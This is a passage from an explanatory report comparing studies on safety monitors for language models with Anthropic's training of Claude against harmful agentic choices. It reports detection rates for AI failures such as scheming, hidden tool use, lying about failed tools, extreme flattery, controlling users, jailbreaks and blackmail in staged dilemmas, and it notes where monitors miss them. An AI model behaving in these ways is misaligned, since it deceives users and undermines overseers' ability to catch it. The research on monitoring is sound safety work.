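| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Training a single monitor on the failures together helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use. It made little difference to flattery, and the single monitor caught fewer jailbreaks than the union. Scheming was the only failure for which the single monitor did clearly better with all six models tested. With hidden tool use, it did better for all three Gemma models but worse for two of the three Qwen models.

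The comparison somewhat favours the union. Each of its six monitors can flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single monitor flags 1%. This difference may explain the small losses in the table. The single monitor's gains on scheming and hidden tool use are more convincing because it achieved them despite this disadvantage. However, it had more training data than any one of the six, so the gains may not be due entirely to variety.

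Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone. They also added a detector that flags conversations unlike the training data. This raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught, both familiar and unfamiliar, from 38.8% to 44.8%. The detector at first also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, but adding 20 Swahili examples to its data cut this to 7.6%.

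### Why the results may differ

The results differ partly because the comparisons differ. Kutasov and colleagues compared training with and without more varied settings. By that standard, variety also helped the Gemma 2 9B monitor. The single monitor caught more of each of the seven kinds of failure than the original did, and the average rose from 31% to 52%. The union reached 47%, so most of the gain did not depend on learning the failures together.

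Averages can also hide uneven results. The Claude experiments report one average over three staged dilemmas, all of which tempt an agent to harm someone to achieve a goal. The monitor study reports separate results for seven quite different failures. A wider range of tests for Claude might also have shown that varied settings help with some and not others.

The tasks also differ. Claude already knew a lot about blackmail and why people object to it, so training may only have had to make it apply that knowledge when acting as an agent. A monitor has to learn where its developer draws the line between safe and unsafe. It can learn little from examples of flattery and jailbreaks about whether code with a security flaw counts as unsafe, which could explain why the monitor caught only 1.9% of insecure code. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same model both to act and to monitor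 on the same varied data.

The kind of variety may matter too. Anthropic put the same harmful requests in new settings, which can teach a model that the setting doesn't change the right response. Feng and colleagues added new kinds of harm, which helps with an unfamiliar kind only if it has something in common with those added. Similarly, in TRIDENT, a model trained on two harm domains became safer in the others, but less so than one trained on all the domains.

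Model size is a less likely explanation, at least over the range that Feng and colleagues tested. Averaged over the seven failures, the single monitor beat the union by 4.9 points for Gemma 2 9B and by 0.7 for Gemma 2 27B. For Qwen2.5 32B, the single monitor was 0.4 points behind. Claude Sonnet 4 may be much larger than any of these models, so the study can't rule out an effect at that scale.

A developer can also use the all-but-one design on a safety training set, by leaving out one harm domain or setting at a time, training on the rest, and measuring behaviour on the part left out. If the model does badly on a part that was left out, that part needs its own examples, however varied the rest of the set is.
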